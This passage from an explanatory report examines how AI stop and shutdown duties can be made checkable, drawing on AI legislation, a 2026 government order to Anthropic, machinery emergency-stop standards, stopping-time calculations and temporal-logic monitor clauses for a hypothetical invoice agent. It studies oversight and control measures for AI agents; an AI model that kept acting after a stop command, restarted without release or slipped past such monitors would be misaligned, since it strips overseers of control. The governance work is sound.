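"Promptly" and "without undue delay" imply a deadline without stating one. Legislators have a reason to leave it out, since no single number suits a chatbot, a credit-scoring program and a surgical robot. A court can decide afterwards that, for example, three hours was too long. For such a duty, the longest-wait monitor described earlier is more useful to a company than a true-or-false verdict, because a court would need the recorded time.

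An individual order can be more exact than the law. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to the headline of an Axios report that Perez cites, the company had 90 minutes to take Fable down. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. "No foreign national has access after 90 minutes" is a safety property, but checking it would have required nationality data that Anthropic lacked.

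Legislators have also tried to define when a system counts as stopped. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. The bill defined this as ending the model's training and the operation of the model and its derivatives, as far as the developer controlled them. This definition covers more than one process but leaves out copies controlled by others. Members of the US Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026.

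Better wording may help less with agents than with other AI systems. Perez had two LLMs classify 1,213 reported incidents of harm from AI. In 632 of them, nobody stopped the system, and a means of stopping it could have existed but didn't. The missing means was legal authority in 506 of these cases and technology in 126. Among agentic systems, technical gaps were more common, with 30 cases compared with 5 legal gaps. Most of those 30 cases involved vehicles and robots, and only six involved software agents, so the figures are weak evidence about systems like the invoice agent.

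### How machine standards choose the number

European machinery law is hardly more precise than the AI Act. It requires an emergency stop to end the dangerous process "as quickly as possible, without creating additional risks", and technical standards supply the details.

IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. A category 0 stop cuts the machine's power at once. A category 1 stop brakes the machine under control and then cuts its power. A category 2 stop brakes it under control and leaves the power on. ISO 13850, the standard for emergency stops, allows only categories 0 and 1. It also requires the stop to remain in effect until someone resets the device by hand, and the reset must not restart the machine.

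Ending the invoice agent's process immediately corresponds to a category 0 stop. Giving it 25 seconds to clean up before ending it corresponds to category 1. Pausing it while its passwords remain valid corresponds to category 2, which would not be acceptable as an emergency stop on a machine.

ISO 13855 connects stopping time to distance. Suppose a light curtain guards a press, so that the press stops when a hand breaks the beam. In the 2010 edition, the minimum distance between the curtain and the danger is

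S = K × T + C,

where K is the speed at which a hand approaches, T is the total time from detection to standstill, and C allows for how far a hand can reach before the curtain detects it. For a curtain that detects objects 14 millimetres wide, K is 2,000 mm per second and C is 0. If the curtain and controls take 0.03 seconds to respond and the press takes 0.17 seconds to stop, T is 0.2 seconds and

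S = 2,000 × 0.2 + 0 = 400 mm.

The same calculation gives the longest stopping time allowed at a given distance. If the curtain stands 400 mm from the press, the press must stop within 0.2 seconds of detection. If worn brakes raise the stopping time to 0.25 seconds, the required distance grows to 500 mm, and the curtain is 100 mm too close. The deadline therefore follows from the harm it is meant to prevent, and a technician can measure whether the press still meets it.

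An operator can make a similar calculation for money. Suppose it can bear a loss of €5,000, a gate limits the agent's payments to €500 a second, and up to €1,000 may already be with the bank when someone gives a stop command. The agent's payments must then end within (5,000 − 1,000) / 500 = 8 seconds of the command.

However, several parts of the machine calculation have no counterpart for software agents. A human hand can only move so fast, but nothing except the gate limits how fast an agent makes payments. A press does its damage in one place, so distance protects people from it. An agent can send a confidential file anywhere in one action, and no stopping time makes that loss small. The press also stops in nearly the same time on every stroke, whereas an agent's stopping time can depend on which tool it is running. A press stays where it is when its power is cut, but a payment order that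 the agent has already passed on can still take effect after the agent is stopped.

### Article 14(4)(e) as checkable clauses

The invoice agent probably isn't a high-risk system under the AI Act, but it can show how the stop provision might be made checkable. As before, the company monitors each session separately and doesn't count the clean-up calls on its list as acts.

| Part of the duty | Checkable clause | Formula | What remains uncheckable |
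|---|---|---|---|
| interrupt | No act takes place from one second after a stop command | G(stop → G_[1,∞) ¬act) | Effects that the log doesn't record |
| come to a halt | The agent halts within 30 seconds | G(stop → F_[0,30] halted) | Whether an unknown copy is still running |
| in a safe state | No transfer is half finished when the agent is halted | G(halted → ¬unfinished) | Whether other unfinished work could also do harm |
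| restart (not in the provision) | After a stop command, no new session starts until a named person releases the system | G(stop → (¬start W released)) | Whether that person had good grounds |
| be able to | Someone tests the button at least every 31 days | F_[0,31 days] test ∧ G(test → F_(0,31 days] test) | Whether the button would have worked between tests |

All five formulas are safety properties, so a monitor with a complete log and a working clock can report every breach. The restart clause comes from the machine standard. Perez found no AI law that fully states when operation may resume.

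The company also has to define "act" carefully. Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, distinguishes attempts from completed effects. If the agent tries to send an email five seconds after the command and the gate refuses it, the interruption has worked, but a monitor that counts attempts as acts would report a permanent violation. Ferrando also points out that filtering the log changes the meaning of a limit stated in steps. If the monitor stops receiving routine diagnostic entries, the same number of steps covers a longer stretch of the run. The clauses avoid this problem by stating their limits in seconds and days.

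The ability to stop the system is the hardest part to check because it concerns what would happen if someone pressed the stop button, and most of the time nobody does. It is similar in this way to the reachability property AG EF response. Regular tests check only a sample of the situations in which someone might press the button.

A stop button that always works is useless if nobody presses it. In February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and the steps caught his clothing. Riders passed for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. Every formula in the table that begins with "stop" would have been satisfied during that time, because nobody gave a stop command. In 340 of the AI incidents that Perez examined, a means of stopping the system was also available and nobody used it.

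A sixth clause can cover part of this gap. The company could require that within ten minutes of every alert, someone either stops the agent or records a reason for letting it continue:

G(alert → F_[0,600] (stop ∨ dismissed)).

A monitor can detect that nobody handled an alert, but not that someone wrongly dismissed one. The OpenAI staff who advised against stopping the run after the June 2026 alert would have complied with this clause if they had recorded their advice within ten minutes.
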